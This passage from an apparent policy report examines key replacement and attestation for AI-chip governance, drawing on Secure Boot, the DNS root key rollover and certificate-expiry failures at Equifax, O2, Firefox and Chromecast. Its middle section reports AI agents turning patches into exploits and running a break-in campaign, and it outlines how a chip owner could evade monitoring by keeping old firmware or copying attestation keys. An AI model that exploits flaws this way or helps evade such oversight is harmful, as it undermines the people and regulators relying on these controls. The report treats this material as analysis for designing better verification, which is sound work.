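Secret Network also wants to rely on cloud companies to confirm that a machine is in a guarded data centre. Flashbots points out that an attestation report alone does not show where the processor is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* finds that Microsoft vouches for its Azure machines with its own certificate chain, while Google provides no such statement for its ordinary confidential machines. Secret Network nevertheless lists Google among the companies that vouch for location, perhaps because a separate Google service for packaged applications issues signed tokens.

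Intel has designed a way for data-centre operators to sign a statement that they control a particular processor, though the tools were not ready when the review appeared. This would suit a customer who trusts the operator but fears outsiders. It is much less useful for a treaty, because the operator is the party under inspection and could truthfully sign that it has custody of the chip. An inspector would have to vouch for the hardware instead, which requires seals, cameras and supervised repairs.

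### Whether AI shortens the time to attack

A months-long wait for a fix is more dangerous if attackers need only hours to exploit the flaw. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that the first known attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018, 1 day before it in 2024 and 7 days before it in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) interprets this to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. But 64 days of the 70-day drop in this average had happened by 2024, before AI agents were much good at exploiting flaws, so AI can't be the main cause.

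The Zero Day Clock, a website run by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, gives more dramatic figures. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* reports that the site's average time from disclosure of a flaw to its first exploitation fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. The site counts only publicly known flaws that someone has exploited, which biases the latest figures downwards because a flaw disclosed in March 2026 and first exploited in 2027 isn't in the data yet. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) cites an average of under 20 hours from the same source and cautions that it may be less relevant than it looks.

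Individual cases are better evidence that AI speeds up turning patches into exploits. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, used a language model to turn published patches for React, a widely used web framework, into a working attack in 30 minutes. Experienced specialists used to need days, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. In November 2026, Laurente-Ticong's *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* reported that Google had found a system designed to do this.

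Criminals have used AI this way on a large scale too. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an investment firm's newsletter, describes a campaign against print-management software that began on 31 August 2026, four days after the software's flaws were disclosed. The AI agents started with an empty workspace and made their first break-in less than four hours later. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 affected organisations in 48 countries. The operator used a cheap open-weight model, so restricting access to the strongest models would not have prevented the campaign.

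Meanwhile, the median time owners take to finish installing a patch has risen from 32 days to 43. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites these figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches.

Suppose a computer maker takes 52 days to release a fix and the owner takes another 43 to install it. If an attacker needs 30 days to prepare, the machine is exposed for 65 days. If AI cuts the preparation to one day, the exposure rises to 94 days. An owner who installed the fix within a week of its release would reduce that to at most 58 days, less than the 65 days the slower owner faced before AI. The 43-day figure covers many kinds of patch, so these totals are only illustrative. Once attackers need almost no time to prepare, they gain little by working faster, and the length of the exposure depends almost entirely on how quickly the maker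 and the owner act.

AI may do more harm before a flaw is disclosed. Intel knew about the 2022 flaw for eight months before the public did, and its plans relied on no outsider finding it in that time. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an unpatched flaw when he knew only roughly what it concerned. If agents can find processor flaws this way, a long private notice period becomes a risk, but a short one leaves computer makers less time to test BIOS updates.

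All of these AI cases involve ordinary software, much of it with public source code. Intel encrypts its microcode, so an attacker learns less from a hardware fix than from a patch to a web framework. But the people who found the 2022 flaw had published their attack code, so nobody needed AI to reproduce the attack.

The number of fixes may also grow. Help Net Security describes a Cloud Security Alliance briefing that advises companies to prepare for a surge of simultaneous patches, because AI finds so many flaws. On an AI server, each firmware fix requires a restart, new reference measurements from the vendor and perhaps a new security certificate.

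### From personal computers to AI data centres

The SGX figures come from thousands of different computer models, many of them in people's homes. An AI data centre with identical servers needs only one firmware release, but all of them would be exposed until it arrived. The data centre's managers may also delay installing it, because restarting the servers interrupts a training run that costs a great deal per day.

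The owners in these studies were mostly busy, unskilled or unaware, and none of the surveys covers an owner who wants the flaw to stay open. A company or government trying to get around a limit on its chips could leave the old firmware in place on purpose, and a fix would then have no effect, however long it had been available. In March 2026, a researcher announced that he had extracted an SGX key from a computer he had. Intel (2026) replied that his test machines lacked the latest fixes and that he had used flaws it had mitigated as far back as 2017.

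A verifier can refuse old firmware, and a licence can require a minimum version. Either gives a reluctant owner a reason to update. But an owner who copied the chip's attestation key before installing the fix could update on time, pass every later check and still use the copied key to sign false reports about other machines. Revoking the key would stop this, but only if the vendor knew the key had been copied.

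A regulator could at least measure ordinary delays better than SGX.Fail did, because attestations would show which firmware each owner had installed. If verifiers kept dated records, the regulator could count the days between a fix's release and each chip's first attestation that it was running the fix, and could send inspectors to the sites that were always last.

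## Planned root key replacements: Secure Boot and the Domain Name System

The delays in the SGX study followed unexpected flaws. Replacing a root of trust should be easier, because its owner can choose the date and prepare for years. Two large replacements reached their deadlines in 2026. Microsoft was replacing the certificates behind Secure Boot on Windows computers, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, was replacing the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS).

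### The keys inside a Windows computer

Secure Boot on a Windows computer relies on a hierarchy of keys and lists in the firmware (Microsoft, *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, 2025).

- The platform key usually belongs to the computer's maker, who uses it to authorise changes to the key exchange keys. (Some makers shipped test platform keys by mistake.)
- The key exchange keys belong to Microsoft and sometimes to the maker. Anyone who holds one can sign changes to the allowed and forbidden lists.
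- The allowed list, or DB, contains certificates. The firmware runs start-up software only if its signature leads back to something on this list.
- The forbidden list, or DBX, contains revocations. The firmware refuses anything on it, even if the signature is genuine.

Microsoft issued its Secure Boot certificates in 2011, and Windows computers all carried the same set for more than a decade. The certificates expired on three dates in 2026.

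| 2011 certificate | Expiry | What Microsoft signed with it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the allowed and forbidden lists | KEK 2K CA 2023 |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June 2026 | Other organisations' boot loaders and the firmware on add-in cards | UEFI CA 2023 and Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October 2026 | The Windows boot loader | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

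The new certificates should last until 2038, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Explains What Happens if PCs Miss June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline*. They may not last that long, because NIST will disallow RSA signatures after 2035 and the new key exchange certificate appears to use a 2,048-bit RSA key, judging by the "2K" in its name.

### A late start

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux, cites a rule of thumb that the authority that issues a certificate should start replacing it halfway through its life. For Microsoft's 15-year certificates from 2011, the halfway point was around the end of 2018. Microsoft generated the new keys in 2023 and began signing other organisations' start-up software with them only in October 2025, eight months before the old certificate expired.

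Microsoft included the new certificates in its monthly updates from 13 May 2025, but at first Windows did not install them in the firmware automatically. The first batch of automatic installations began on 13 January 2026, about five months before the first old certificate was due to expire. Microsoft used diagnostic data to identify combinations of PC model and firmware that could be updated safely. The June update extended automatic installation to most supported consumer PCs that send such data, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 is now automatically rolling out the Secure Boot 2023 certificate* (2026).

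Microsoft had reason to be careful, since a mistake at this level can stop a computer from starting. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices*, Nuno Costa, who runs Windows servicing at Microsoft, describes a rollout across "millions of unique device configurations". A careful rollout is slow, and by 2026 Microsoft had little time left to complete it.

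### Whether a missed date left a permanent gap

Computers that missed the dates still start and install ordinary Windows updates. But according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), they no longer receive updates to the Windows boot manager, additions to the forbidden list or fixes for newly discovered flaws in the start-up process. Secure Boot stays on and still blocks software that was already on the forbidden list. It fails open gradually, giving false assurance only about software that Microsoft revokes later.

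Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security tools, warned that missing the deadline would open a "permanent gap". It argued that Microsoft could no longer validly sign changes with the expired key, and that an old computer would not recognise the new one. The forbidden list could then not be updated unless the computer's maker supplied new firmware.

This is true of Microsoft but not of the computer. In May 2026, a user asked on a Microsoft forum whether a forgotten computer that had only the old certificates could still install the new ones if it was switched on that December. Arden White of Microsoft confirmed that it could, because the firmware doesn't check the expiry date. The repair takes three steps.

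1. Windows downloads an update that adds the 2023 certificates. Microsoft signed it with the old key, which the computer still trusts.
2. The firmware checks the signature, ignores the date and stores the new certificates.
3. The computer can then accept revocations that Microsoft signs with the new key.

Microsoft, as the signer, enforces the certificates' expiry dates. *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) explains that the company cannot use expired certificates to sign new components or updates. A computer that is late to update therefore misses new revocations only until it installs the 2023 certificates.

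The gap is permanent only for machines that can never store the new key exchange certificate, and Eclypsium's warning holds for them. The maker must use its platform key to approve adding that certificate, and may never do so for a model it no longer supports. Even then, the obstacle is partly policy, because firmware that ignores expiration dates would presumably accept another revocation signed with the 2011 key if Microsoft were willing to sign one.

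The same leniency would let someone who stole the 2011 private key keep signing changes for these computers after 2026. Installing the new certificates does not by itself remove the old ones, so Microsoft must guard the expired keys until every computer that trusts them is out of use or has had them revoked.

A deadline in 2027 is stricter because the device itself enforces it. Windows computers use another set of certificates to verify Microsoft's update servers, and these expire on 17 May or 19 June, depending on the version. Help Net Security's *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (2026) reports that computers without replacements will lose access to Windows Update until someone installs the required update by hand. A forgotten computer that could fetch its Secure Boot certificates automatically in December 2026 may need a technician by July 2027.

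### Who was left behind

Microsoft supplies the new certificates only to supported versions of Windows. Support for Windows 10 ended on 14 October 2025, except for customers with extended support or certain long-term editions. Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026* points out that the Home and Pro editions of Windows 11 version 24H2 lost support on 13 October 2026, six days before the boot loader certificate expired. Computers with Secure Boot turned off do not receive the new certificates either, so an owner who turns it back on later may start with the 2011 certificates.

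Other machines run supported software, but their firmware can't accept the change. Microsoft (2026) published an explanation for their owners on 29 June 2026, five days after the first expiry. Some updates are on hold while Microsoft and the manufacturers work on a known fault. Others are blocked by hardware or firmware limits, and the manufacturer may no longer support the model. According to Eclypsium, the 14th to 16th generations of Dell's PowerEdge servers had new firmware by the end of 2025, but the 12th and 13th will never get it.

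Servers also need more manual work than home computers. Windows Report notes that administrators must apply the certificates to Windows Server themselves. Microsoft published instructions on 23 February 2026, four months before the first expiry. Companies often block diagnostic data, so Microsoft cannot tell whether the change is safe for their machines. An isolated site has to bring in the update and test it without Microsoft's automatic system.

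A computer can also lose the new certificates after installing them. The firmware holds an active set and a default set, and Windows changes only the active one. If a technician resets the firmware or replaces the motherboard, the computer may return to the 2011 defaults, reject its newer boot loader and fail to start. Microsoft provides a recovery tool, and Eclypsium advises installing the maker's firmware update first so that the defaults are current. Such a reset is the main way the replacement makes a computer fail closed, and it affects owners who followed Microsoft's instructions.

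### Confidential virtual machines and card firmware

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Customers who use the confidential mode on Nvidia's GPUs generally run their workloads inside a confidential virtual machine, which has encrypted memory.

Each virtual machine with Secure Boot has its own simulated firmware, keys and lists. Updating the physical server doesn't change these, so a company with 500 servers that each run 20 virtual machines has 10,500 sets of certificates to update. A cloud provider can put the new certificates in the template for future machines, but somebody has to update long-running machines from inside each one. Microsoft's rollout log has an entry dated 13 May 2026, six weeks before the first expiry, for separate guidance on confidential virtual machines.

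The update may also cause attestation to fail. A computer's start-up measurements include its Secure Boot lists, so adding a certificate changes the fingerprint. Eclypsium warns that BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption, will require a recovery key after the change if the owner has tied it to this measurement. A remote verifier with a strict policy would similarly reject a properly updated confidential virtual machine, because its fingerprint would no longer match the reference. The verifier's owner can avoid this by accepting both the old and new fingerprints during the changeover, then removing the old one.

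Graphics cards are affected through their option ROM, a small program on the card that the server runs during start-up. In an AI server, the GPU checks its own firmware against Nvidia's key, and the server separately checks the card's option ROM against Microsoft's certificates.

The 2011 certificate covered both option ROMs (the firmware on add-in cards) and boot loaders from companies other than Microsoft. Microsoft has now given each its own certificate, so an operator can accept option ROMs without accepting every outside boot loader that Microsoft signed. This is an improvement for a Windows server, but a Linux server usually needs both certificates because most versions of Linux start through a small loader that Microsoft signs.

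During the changeover, cards and servers of different ages may not work together. An old server without the new certificates would reject a card whose option ROM carries only a 2023 signature. Debian reports the opposite problem on some new computers, which trust only the 2023 certificates and reject older software. Its solution is a loader with both signatures, though it expects a few machines with faulty firmware to reject that loader too. If a server rejects an accelerator's option ROM, the accelerator may still work once the operating system loads its driver. But a server that starts through a network or storage card may not start if it rejects that card's option ROM.

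### How many computers were ready

Microsoft has not published a completion rate. On 24 June, the day of the first expiry, Microsoft's *Best practices for deploying Secure Boot certificate updates* (2026) said that many organisations had finished and others were close, but gave no numbers. In September, Centrum.cz found no count either, and a Microsoft update was still adding device models to the automatic rollout. Two days after the October expiry, Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* reported that the rollout was still proceeding in stages.

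The June dates passed without mass failures, according to Centrum.cz. This is weak evidence that the replacement worked, because the firmware does not check the date and an unprepared computer would have started anyway. The next time Microsoft has to revoke a flawed boot loader will be a better test, because some computers will be unable to accept the revocation. Microsoft's earlier revocations were slow to take effect even on computers with valid certificates.

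### The root key of the Domain Name System

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures, so that a resolver (a server that looks up names for users) can check that nobody altered the answer. These checks all depend on one root key pair. ICANN keeps the private half, and each resolver that checks signatures stores a copy of the public half.

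ICANN replaces the key in four steps, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). It generates a new key, publishes it in advance, starts signing with it and then revokes the old one. A resolver with automatic updating can detect and verify the new key during the second step because the old key signs the list that contains it. The resolver trusts the new key after observing it in that list for 30 days.

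A resolver that does not have the new key when ICANN switches to it fails closed. It can no longer verify DNS answers, so its users lose access to websites and email. The operator can end the outage by installing the key or by turning off the signature check. With the check off, the resolver fails open and accepts answers without verifying them.

ICANN planned its first replacement for October 2017 but postponed it after measurements showed that too many resolvers were not ready. The measurements came from a new feature that let some resolvers report which root keys they trusted. ICANN and its partner Verisign used the extra year to contact operators and the software developers who had left the new key out of their code, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. The switch took place on 11 October 2018 with a few avoidable disruptions.

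ICANN generated a key for the second replacement in 2023 but retired it because the hardware modules that held it were nearing the end of their support. It generated another in 2024 and published it on 11 January 2025, 21 months before the planned switch. According to an operators' notice preserved by The Mail Archive, publishing the key early allowed ICANN to switch sooner in an emergency.

ICANN made the switch on 11 October 2026. Four days later it announced that the replacement had gone as planned, although it was assessing reports of affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found only isolated failures. One administrator reported that mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu Linux could no longer look up signed domains, so messages piled up. The owner of an ASUS home router found that its firmware contained only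 the old key. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

Nobody had a complete list of unprepared resolvers before the switch. Two days before it, Huston (2026) was still asking in *Rolling the root key* how many resolvers had learned the new key. Branscombe (2026) warned in *Key change* of trouble where AI-written code had set up its own DNS configuration, because automatic updates might not reach it.

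The next replacement will be harder because ICANN also intends to change the algorithm. Domain Brief reports that ICANN will generate an ECDSA key in 2027 and phase out the RSA key in 2029. NIST will disallow ECDSA after 2035, so ICANN may need a post-quantum replacement within about six years of dropping RSA.

### The jammed safe

ICANN keeps the root key in hardware security modules at two guarded sites in the United States. Several times a year, staff and trusted outsiders open the safes and use the key in a recorded ceremony, normally to produce the signatures the DNS will need over the following quarter.

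In February 2020, a faulty lock prevented staff from opening a safe at the California site. A locksmith had to drill it open, and the ceremony took place on 16 February instead of 12 February. The delay did not affect internet users, because the new signatures were not due to take effect until April. If ICANN had scheduled the ceremony for the last day of March, a four-day delay could have stopped resolvers around the world from verifying any name.

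The pandemic disrupted the next ceremony, in April. ICANN held it with fewer people in the room and signed nine months of material instead of three, so that nobody would have to travel again that year. This reduced the risk of a missed ceremony, but ICANN had to protect a larger stock of signatures until they were used.

IANA (2026), the part of ICANN that manages the root, reported a sixteenth consecutive audit of the key without exceptions, for the period ending in November 2025. A clean audit is good evidence that the custodians followed their procedures, but equipment can still fail, as it did when the safe jammed during one of the audited years.

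### What an AI chip regime could copy

Both organisations had time to prepare, a way to deliver the new keys, some information about who had them, and the authority to act. An AI chip regime would have some of these advantages.

| Condition | Secure Boot | DNS root | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Expiry dates known since 2011; new certificates available 13 months ahead | New key published 21 months ahead | Years for a planned change, but perhaps none after a leak |
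| Update channel | Windows Update and makers' firmware | Automatic updating in resolvers | Vendors' firmware and drivers, carried in by hand at isolated sites |
| Telemetry | Diagnostic data, often missing from company servers | Partial reports from resolvers | Attestation, if the owner runs it |
| Responsible body | Microsoft, with each computer maker | ICANN | The vendor for attestation; nobody yet for licences or a treaty |

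AI chips could provide better telemetry than Secure Boot or the Domain Name System. If each chip signed a report of its firmware version and the keys it accepts, a regulator could count the unprepared chips before the key switch. ICANN and Microsoft never had such a count for all their users. Fleet Intelligence could help provide one for newer Nvidia chips, but not for Hopper.

The weakest point is the body responsible for replacing the key. ICANN postponed its first replacement of the Domain Name System's root key for a year on its own authority. Under a treaty, several states might have to agree to a postponement, and one of them might prefer that the other parties' chips stop working.

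Deadlines for chip licences would also be stricter. ICANN could postpone its key change because the old root key still worked, and Secure Boot firmware did not enforce the expiry date. A chip licence is meant to stop the chip when it expires, because the chip's owner may be the person it restricts. An authoriser can allow more time by distributing the new key long before retiring the old one, as ICANN did, and by renewing licences early.

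Most of the owners in these two cases also wanted the replacement to succeed, or at least had no reason to obstruct it. An AI company that had obtained a leaked licence key would want its chips to trust that key for as long as possible, so the regulator would have to make the new firmware compulsory. Every chip would also need a spare public key or some other way to accept a new one. FlexHEG allows this, but Petrie's off-switch does not.

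Organizations also need practice at replacing root keys. ICANN first replaced the Domain Name System's root key eight years after creating it, and found that some developers had forgotten to prepare. Nvidia's device certificates have no expiry date, so nothing forces anyone to practice replacing the keys above them. A regulator could require one planned replacement within a chip's first two years of service, while the vendor still employs the engineers who designed the chip.

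## Case reports: expired certificates and lost keys

Microsoft and ICANN chose their dates and had years to prepare. In four of the five cases here, somebody missed a certificate's expiry date, and in the fifth, somebody lost a share of a key. In each case, an investigator or the organisation itself later explained what went wrong.

### Equifax: an inspection device that stopped inspecting

Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had a device that decrypted traffic to and from its online dispute portal so that its intrusion detection systems could inspect it. The device needed a current certificate. When the certificate expired, the default setting let traffic through uninspected, according to a congressional report quoted in *Chain of causality in Equifax breach (expired certificates disabling IPS capabilities)*, a question on Stack Exchange. The portal kept working, so its users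 had no reason to report a problem.

Attackers began taking data from Equifax on 13 May 2017, after getting in through a flaw the company had failed to patch. *Data Protection* (2018), a Government Accountability Office report, links the missing patch to a second lapse in upkeep, an out-of-date mailing list. Equifax had circulated a warning about the flaw in March, but the list left out the people responsible for the affected portal.

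The theft went on for about 76 days. On 29 July, a network administrator doing routine checks found the expired certificate and replaced it. Once inspection resumed, the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion. Equifax blocked several internet addresses and took the portal offline the next day. The attackers had obtained personal information on at least 145.5 million people in the United States, a figure later raised to 148 million.

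Official accounts disagree about how long the certificate had been expired. Equifax officials told GAO that it expired about ten months before the breach, which would be July 2016. The Federal Trade Commission also gives ten months. The House Oversight Committee's majority staff report (2018) says the device had been inactive for 19 months.

The committee's report also gives 31 January 2016 as the date the portal's certificate expired. It was renewed 545 days later, or just under 18 months. The committee may have reached 19 months by counting every calendar month from January 2016 to July 2017.

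The January date is the most convincing, because the committee took it from documents about one particular certificate. GAO relied on Equifax's officials and did not verify the company's security controls. The ten-month figure could also refer to a different certificate. Equifax had let more than 300 expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains, according to *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). Equifax disputed many of the committee's factual findings, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). Whichever date is correct, the device was unable to inspect encrypted traffic throughout the theft.

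Someone at Equifax had noticed the problem almost four months before the theft began. Security Boulevard's *Equifax Data Breach Could Have Been Entirely Preventable* (2018) quotes an internal tracker entry from 20 January 2017, which recorded that the inspection devices were missing certificates and that this limited the company's view of web-based attacks. The committee blamed unclear lines of authority in Equifax's IT management, which would fit with nobody being responsible for acting on the entry.

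If the device had blocked traffic when the certificate expired, Equifax's portal would have gone down on 31 January 2016. The embarrassing outage would probably have led someone to renew the certificate within days.

Monitoring of AI data centres could fail in the same way. A regulator that receives no alerts can't tell whether the operator is complying or the monitor has stopped working. To check the monitor, the regulator could send a harmless daily test message that should trigger an alert, and investigate whenever no alert arrives. The test has to pass through the same equipment as real traffic, because checking only that the device was switched on would not have revealed the failure at Equifax.

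### O2, Firefox and Chromecast: sudden outages

O2, a British mobile network, used software from the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson to track its customers' connections as they moved around. Ericsson's programmers had written a certificate into the software itself. The certificate expired at 04:30 on 6 December 2018, and the software failed. *O2 network outage* (2019), a decision by the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, as well as those of other companies that use its network.

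O2's incident team started work within 20 minutes, but the cause was so unusual that O2 and Ericsson needed about 12 hours to find a fix. O2 then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network and finished at 03:12 the next morning.

Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) names an expired certificate as the main issue. It says that the fault was in two versions of the software, used by customers in several countries, and that Ericsson was withdrawing the faulty software. Tech Monitor (2018) put the number of countries at an estimated 11.

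Ofcom found that O2 had not broken its legal duty to protect the network. O2 had a contract that covered testing and had tested the software, but its tests were not designed to find this kind of error, and nobody had told it about the certificate. Ofcom now expects operators to ask their suppliers for specific assurances about certificates and has added questions about expiry to its regular checks on the industry.

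The operator of an AI data centre would find it harder to claim not to have known that a certificate was about to expire, because Nvidia's attestation results list the expiry date of each certificate chain. However, only Nvidia can renew the certificates.

A misunderstanding led to Firefox disabling nearly all add-ons, starting on 4 May 2019. Mozilla, which makes the browser, signs every add-on, and Firefox accepts an add-on only if its certificate leads through an intermediate certificate to a Mozilla root. The intermediate certificate expired early that day. Each copy of Firefox rechecks its add-ons about once a day, at a different time for each user, so the failure spread over the following 24 hours.

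Mozilla says its staff learned of the problem within about an hour and shipped a first fix in under 12 hours. Re-signing more than 15,000 add-ons would have taken too long, so they issued a new intermediate certificate with the same name and key as the old one, which made the existing signatures valid again. They delivered it through a channel Mozilla normally used for experiments. Users who had turned that channel off, often for privacy, had to turn it on or wait for a new version of the browser.

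According to Mozilla's post-mortem, published that July, the team that signed add-ons knew the certificate was about to expire. A reminder would not have helped, because the team believed that Firefox ignored the date. They had some reason to believe this, since engineers had earlier switched off the date check for the certificates one level down.

The add-ons failed closed, but many of them were privacy and security tools, so the browser kept running without their protection. Tor Browser, an anonymous browser based on Firefox, lost NoScript, an add-on that blocks potentially dangerous scripts on web pages. The Tor Project told users who needed NoScript that they could turn off signature checking until the next release. This restored NoScript but let the browser run unsigned add-ons, and users who forgot to turn the check back on stayed exposed to that risk.

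Google's Chromecast plays video or music from a phone on a television or speaker. On 9 March 2025, phones could no longer connect to second-generation Chromecasts or the Chromecast Audio, both released in 2015. The phone app checks that a Chromecast is genuine by following its certificate up to a Google root, and a CA certificate in that chain had expired after ten years. The hardware still worked, and the devices had their original keys.

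Owners noticed the same day. Tom Hebb, an independent developer, traced the fault to the certificate before Google had explained it publicly. Google asked owners not to reset their devices and began sending out a fix about four days after the expiry. Owners who had already tried a reset, which was a sensible step, had to wait longer because they could not set up their devices again until Google also updated the phone app.

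This case is the closest of the five to a failed attestation, because a remote party rejected genuine hardware over a certificate that the hardware's owner could not renew. Nvidia's device certificates avoid this problem because they have no set end date in Intel's sample, but the certificates for Nvidia's reference measurements are still exposed to it.

Ericsson and Mozilla could have found their problems by setting the clock forward on a test machine. A buyer of Blackwell servers could do the same with a test verifier set to January 2028, when both manifest certificates in Intel's sample will have expired. The verifier would need an exception for revocation responses, which are valid for only a day and would all appear out of date.

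### The cryptologists' election: a lost key share

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for cryptographers, elects its officers with Helios, an online voting system that keeps individual votes encrypted. In 2025, three trustees each held a share of the decryption key, and decrypting the result required all three shares. The association chose this arrangement so that no two trustees could collude to read votes.

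Voting closed in mid-November, but the trustees could not decrypt the result because one of them had irretrievably lost his private key. The association called the loss an honest human mistake. On 21 November, it declared the election void and opened a new one that ran until 20 December.

The association required only two of three key shares for the rerun. It also replaced the trustee, who had resigned, and promised a written procedure for trustees to follow before and during the vote. Lowering the threshold guards against lost keys but, as usual, increases the risk from stolen ones, and two trustees could now collude to read votes. The written procedure may matter as much as the new threshold. If each trustee had to decrypt a test message the day before voting opened, the association could, with little effort, discover any key lost by then in time to replace it.

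The association could hold its election again, but the loss of a licence key for Petrie's off-switch would have no such remedy.

### How long each lapse went unnoticed

The table measures time from the moment of the lapse. For Equifax it uses the committee's date.

| Case | Missed duty | Failure mode | Time to detection | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Renew the certificate on an inspection device | Failed open | 355 days to an internal note; 545 days until someone acted | 545 days |
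| O2 | Replace a certificate hardcoded in Ericsson's software | Failed closed | Within 20 minutes | Almost 23 hours |
| Firefox | Renew an intermediate certificate | Add-ons failed closed; the protection they gave failed open | About an hour | Under 12 hours for the first fix; days for some users |
| Chromecast | Replace a ten-year CA certificate | Failed closed | The same day | Fix began after about four days |
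| Cryptologists' election | Keep a share of the key | Failed closed | Unknown; found when the trustees needed the key | Impossible; the rerun took a month |

Users or staff noticed the three sudden outages within a day, while the lapse at Equifax lasted a year and a half. The lost key share failed closed, but only when somebody tried to use the key, so the loss could have gone unnoticed while the key stayed in storage. Backup copies of a licence key carry the same risk, since years may pass before anyone needs them.

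Like other case reports, these five overrepresent dramatic failures and can't show how often such lapses happen. Many lapses go unrecorded. Equifax had 300 expired certificates, but the public knows about only one in any detail.

The selection also distorts the comparison in the table. People notice an outage whatever its cause, but a lapse that fails open becomes a case report only if something else exposes it. If nobody had broken into the portal, the 545-day lapse would probably never have become public. Other monitoring devices may have failed unnoticed for longer.

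### Short-lived certificates and automatic renewal

*Was the root cause of the O2 outage really an expired certificate?* (2018), a post on the system administrator's blog Everything Sysadmin, argues that an outage like O2's has several contributing factors and no single root cause. The factors it lists include expiry dates that nobody monitors, a renewal process so complex that everyone hopes someone else will handle it, and renewals so rare that staff never get good at them.

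The web industry is responding to expired certificates by making renewals too frequent to do by hand. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, approved Apple's proposal to shorten the life of public website certificates in stages. The proposal also requires certificate authorities to confirm more often that an applicant controls the website's domain.

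| Certificates issued from | Maximum life | Renewals a year, at least | How long a domain check stays valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 1 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 2 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 4 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 8 | 10 days |

With automatic renewal, a program on the server requests a new certificate from the certificate authority, proves that it controls the domain and installs the result. Programs commonly start renewal when a third of the certificate's life remains. For a 47-day certificate, that leaves about 16 days to retry if the first attempt fails.

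Frequent renewal also tests the process. If a firewall change breaks the renewal program for a 47-day certificate, the failure shows up within seven weeks, when the person who made the change probably still remembers it. The engineers who set up a ten-year certificate like Chromecast's may have left long before anyone finds out whether the renewal works.

Short certificate lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen key, which matters because browsers often fail to check whether a certificate has been revoked. This protection works only if the server generates a new key at each renewal. If the server keeps the old key, the thief can use the stolen copy with the new certificate.

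Shorter certificate lifetimes make a lapse more likely for anyone who still renews by hand. An administrator who completes 99% of renewals on time has a 94% chance of missing none over six yearly renewals, but only a 62% chance over the 48 renewals that a 47-day certificate would need in the same period. To keep the chance at 94%, the failure rate per renewal has to fall to about an eighth. Automatic retries can easily achieve that when faults are brief, but they don't help with an expired account or a full disk, which would make every attempt fail.

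Automation would have helped in only one of the five cases, Equifax, and only if the company had set it up carefully. The inspection device needed its own copy of the certificate and key. A company that automated renewal on its web server but forgot the inspection device could leave the device unable to inspect traffic eight times a year instead of once.

The schedule covers only public website certificates, so it would not apply to the other four cases. Ericsson would have needed to release new software. Automatic renewal doesn't normally cover certificates like Mozilla's intermediate and Google's CA certificate, because an authority's staff usually issue them by hand from a root key they keep offline. The cryptologists lost a key, which no certificate could replace. For the certificates in the chain above an AI chip, listing expiry dates and testing with the clock set forward would probably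 prevent more failures than shortening certificate lifetimes.

### Dependence on a live issuer

Automatic renewal makes every device depend on its certificate issuer being online. Suppose a data-centre company renews its certificates on different days, and a cyberattack takes its issuer offline for 47 days. If the company uses 47-day certificates, the first expire on day 16 of the outage and the last on day 47, so every service that relies on them fails. If it uses 398-day certificates and renews them 30 days early, under 5% expire, because only those with fewer than 47 days left when the outage began run out.

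A 47-day outage is extreme, and the company could switch to another issuer if its devices already trusted one. But Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates automatically, offers some that last only about six days. A service that renewed those when a third of their life remained could fail after a two-day outage. Most public websites can choose among issuers, but an AI chip might accept only certificates from its manufacturer or a treaty body, so its owner couldn't switch during an outage.

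An issuer can also refuse to renew, which is a drawback for a website but the whole purpose of a chip licence.

### Isolated data centres

A data centre with no outside connection can't automatically renew certificates from a public authority. It can run its own on-site certificate authority, and its machines can renew from that as often as the operator likes. The public schedule doesn't apply to a private authority, whose owner sets the limits. This works well for encrypting traffic between servers, because the operator relies only on its own machines.

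A certificate authority that the operator controls does not work for evidence that outsiders rely on, because a regulator that distrusts the operator can't accept its certificates. The regulator could place its own issuing device inside the site, in a sealed enclosure with a limited supply of licences, but its inspectors would then have to maintain and guard it.

Carrying renewals in by hand is simpler. If each certificate lasted 47 days, the site would need at least eight deliveries a year, and a courier delayed by a week could stop the machines. The issuer could send a year's certificates in advance, each becoming valid when the previous one expires. But someone who stole the series and its keys would have a year's access, so the short life of each certificate would give little protection.

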